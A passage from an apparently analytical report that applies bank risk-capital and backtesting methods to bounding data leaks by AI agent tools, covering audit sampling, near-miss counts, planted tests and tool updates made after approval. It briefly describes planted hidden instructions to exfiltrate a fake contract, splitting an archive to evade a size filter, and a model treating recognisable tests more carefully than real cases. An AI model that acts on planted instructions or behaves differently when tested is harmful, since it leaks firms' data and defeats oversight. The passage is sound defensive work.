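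Non-modellable risk factors account for 21.3% of the new internal-model charge for large banks, and the risks that banks can model account for 40.9%, according to a Basel monitoring report cited by ISDA. At UBS, an older charge for risks outside the model made up 37.5% of market-risk capital, according to Risk.net headlines. The European Commission accepts that the contribution of non-modellable factors may be "larger than originally expected". It attributes this partly to a shortage of outside price data, which suppliers have had little reason to develop because few banks use the new models.

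These figures show that the charge is large. Showing that it is excessive would require comparing it with the losses that banks actually suffer on poorly observed factors. ISDA represents firms that would benefit from a lower charge, and the Commission wants to protect European banks from competitors under looser rules. The charge also seems to matter less than other parts of the rules. ISDA's *US Basel III Endgame* (2026) estimates that easier treatment of these factors would cut risk-weighted assets at the eight largest US banks by $6 billion, while better recognition of diversification would cut them by $22 billion in the same scenario.

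The Commission would make the penalty more gradual. From January 2027 until the end of 2029, a bank could include a risk factor in its main model with two observed prices a year, but it would have to assume that it needs longer to sell the position. If it had seven prices, too few under the ordinary rules, it would divide 250 days by seven and round up to the next permitted period, 40 days. MLex's *Bank-specific multiplier to offset Basel III rules put forward by EU Commission* (2026) reported in June that the European Parliament and Council had three months to oppose the measure, which could be extended by another three.

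The firm's trial-based bounds fall gradually as evidence accumulates, but a rarely used tool keeps a bound based entirely on usage until it has had a full trial. A few hundred test calls could justify a moderately lower bound, and the prospect of one would give suppliers a reason to help with testing.

### Auditing a random sample of components

An operator with hundreds of bounded components can adapt backtesting by choosing some at random, testing them fully and counting those that exceed their bounds. The exact binomial limit, with exceedances counted in place of leaks, shows how large a share of all the components may exceed their bounds:

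| Components tested | Exceedances | Share that may exceed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 0 | Just under 5% |
| 59 | 1 | 7.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% |

The operator shouldn't copy the banks' tolerance for exceedances. The banks' zones are meant to avoid penalising a bank for bad luck when its model is accurate, whereas the operator is trying to show that its bounds are sound. The Saudi central bank's *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones* allows for other sample sizes by recalculating the zone boundaries from binomial probabilities. If exactly 5% of components exceed their bounds, there is a 7% chance of six or more exceedances in 59 audits, so a green zone calculated this way might run from zero to five. But five exceedances in 59 audits are compatible with as many as 17% of components exceeding their bounds.

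The table assumes a large collection of components. If the firm has forty minor tools, tests thirty and finds none that exceeds its bound, it can conclude at 95% confidence that at most two of the forty do. If three did, the chance that all three were among the ten untested tools would be about 1%.

Chance also affects each audit. A component exactly at its bound of 1 leak in 10,000 calls will average three leaks in 30,000 calls. If the auditors fail any component that leaks seven or more times, they will wrongly fail this one about 3% of the time. A component twice as leaky as its bound will still pass 61% of the time, and one four times as leaky will pass 5% of the time. A clean set of 59 audits therefore shows mainly that few components are far above their bounds. It doesn't limit how leaky those few are, so the operator still needs to isolate components that could do serious damage.

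Some audits need fewer than 30,000 calls. If a bound depends on how rarely staff use a tool, the auditors can check the logs and confirm that something outside the model enforces the usage limit. If a bound depends on isolation, they test the barrier by attacking it. If a bound was taken from a stand-in for the component, they need to test the component itself.

Auditors should copy the banks' rule for missing data and count an exceedance whenever they choose a component and can't test it. Without this rule, the servers hardest to test would drop out of the sample, and the rest would look safer than the whole collection. The rule is harsh on suppliers who have only retired a server, or even improved it. In *Exposed by Design*, nine of the servers that vanished between scans had critical ratings, and their owners had either repaired them or taken them down.

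An exceedance should affect more than one component, because if a mail tool exceeds its default rate, that rate is probably too low for other mail tools as well. A bank that moves from four exceedances to five has to raise its multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70, an increase of 13%. The same increase would take the office assistant's total from 9.8 to 11.1 leaks in 10,000 tasks. That is over its limit, so the firm would have to restrict something while it investigated.

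### Rare and severe harms

Counting exceedances doesn't work for harms that should almost never happen. Suppose the firm claims that the email connector sends out the whole contract archive in no more than 1 of 10 million tasks, and staff run a million tasks a year. If the true rate is ten times the bound, the firm will see only one leak a year on average, and it has a 37% chance of seeing none in a given year.

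*Near misses* are more frequent. If the mail server blocks any message large enough to hold the archive, the firm can count the blocked messages. Suppose it counts 40 in a million tasks, which gives a 95% upper limit of 52. If the block also stopped all 10,000 oversized messages in a trial, it fails in at most 3 of 10,000 attempts. The upper limit on the rate of successful leaks is then

(52/1,000,000) × (3/10,000) ≈ 1.6 in 100 million tasks,

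well below the bound. The two limits together give about 90% confidence. Multiplying is legitimate here because the second figure is the failure rate among attempts, but the trial messages have to resemble real attempts. A connector that splits the archive into a hundred small messages would get every one of them past the block.

The firm can also treat a rise in near misses as a warning before anything leaks. If the server blocks 40 messages in one month after blocking 40 in the whole previous year, the firm should suspect the connector, even though the block has worked each time.

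A fall in near misses is harder to interpret, because the connector may have improved or the server may have stopped recording blocked messages. The firm can find out with *planted tests*, such as a fake contract containing a unique phrase, along with a hidden instruction to mail it out. If the barriers stop the contract and the log records the attempt, both are working. After 300 planted tests without a miss, the rule of three says that up to 1% could still get through, at 95% confidence. That many tests are far too few to show a rate of 1 in 10 million, but they would quickly reveal a filter that someone had switched off.

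The firm has to leave planted tests out of its count of near misses, or it will mistake its own tests for attacks. The firm should also vary the tests, because a capable main model might recognise a standard fake contract and handle it more carefully than a real one.

### Components that change after approval

In a *rug pull*, a supplier changes what a tool does after the user has agreed to it. Voice assistants had this problem before AI agents did. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 Amazon Alexa skills that found, among other things, changes to the software behind a skill after its approval. An ordinary update from an honest supplier can invalidate a bound in the same way.

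A bound can also lapse while the component's code stays the same. If the email connector gains permission to open shared folders, it can leak files it could not reach during the trials. A new summarising sub-model needs a new comparison with the main model, and the existing comparison lapses if the main model changes or no longer qualifies as a reference.

Operators can combine several protections against such changes, although nobody appears to have measured how much each one reduces leaks.

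**Version pinning** means installing one exact release and refusing all others. It suits the summarising sub-model, which runs from a fixed copy on the firm's own machines. It can't protect the firm from changes to a remote service like the search plugin, because the supplier decides what runs there. A pinned component also keeps its faults. Of the 68 vulnerabilities that *Exposed by Design* reported, 49 were still under embargo to give the servers' owners time to fix them. An operator who waits for a public warning before replacing a pinned version may therefore wait up to 90 days.

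**Signed descriptions** carry a cryptographic signature from the supplier, which lets the host program check who wrote a tool's description and whether anyone has altered it. This stops an outsider from rewriting the description on its way to the firm. But a dishonest supplier can sign a harmful description, and a signature doesn't prove that the server behaves as described. There is little experience with signing to judge from. It was still only a proposal on ClawHub, the public registry of skills that Koc and colleagues studied in May 2026.

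**Re-approval** requires a new review whenever a component changes. The workload looks manageable. If the firm's forty minor tools changed as often as entries in the official MCP registry, where 11.9% changed within 30 days, reviewers would have about five to examine each month. Noticing the changes is harder, because client programs generally don't alert users to them. The firm can store a fingerprint of each tool's description and compare it at every connection. It should take the fingerprint from the live server, because *Exposed by Design* warns that live servers may differ substantially from their registry entries. This check wouldn't detect a server that changes its behaviour but keeps its description. The review also needs more than one scanner, since the three used on ClawHub rarely agreed.

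**Automatic suspension** switches a component off as soon as a trigger occurs, such as a changed fingerprint, a new permission or a missed test. The firm has to do this in its own host program, because it can't rely on a registry to remove bad components. Koc and colleagues cite research on PyPI, the main public registry of Python software, which found that malicious packages stayed available through copies of the registry after they were discovered.

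The main danger is false alarms, as banks have found. A test in the Basel rules compares the daily profits and losses in a trading desk's risk model with those from the bank's pricing systems, and a desk that fails badly loses the right to use its model. ISDA complains that well-hedged desks often fail because their gains and losses nearly cancel out, so small differences dominate the result. The European Commission agrees that failures don't necessarily indicate a faulty model, and its 2026 measure would make the test a monitoring tool until the end of 2029. An operator whose assistant loses its search plugin every time a server restarts will probably switch off the suspension rule too. The operator could instead suspend a component at once for a new permission or a changed description, but allow several failed connections before treating an outage as a missed test.

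### What happens when a bound lapses

A component whose bound has lapsed can sometimes stay in use. If a trading desk exceeds its 99% limit more than 12 times in a year, the Basel rules require it to use a standard method of calculating capital, but it can go on trading. The firm can prepare a similar fallback for each component and put it in the record.

Suppose the firm has to install a new version of the email connector to fix a security fault. After 3,000 clean calls, the bound on the new version is 13.6 in 10,000 at the confidence level used for the total. Adding 8.4 for the other parts gives 22 in 10,000, more than twice the risk limit. The firm can restore the mail server's block on all outside addresses, which still lets staff write to colleagues, and lift it when the full trial of 30,000 calls finishes the next day.

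The search plugin's fallback is to stay off, because its bound depends on barriers that may have failed. The summarising sub-model can fall back to summarising documents only for people who are allowed to read them in full. In each case, someone other than the employee whose work was interrupted should restore normal use, and only after seeing the new test result.
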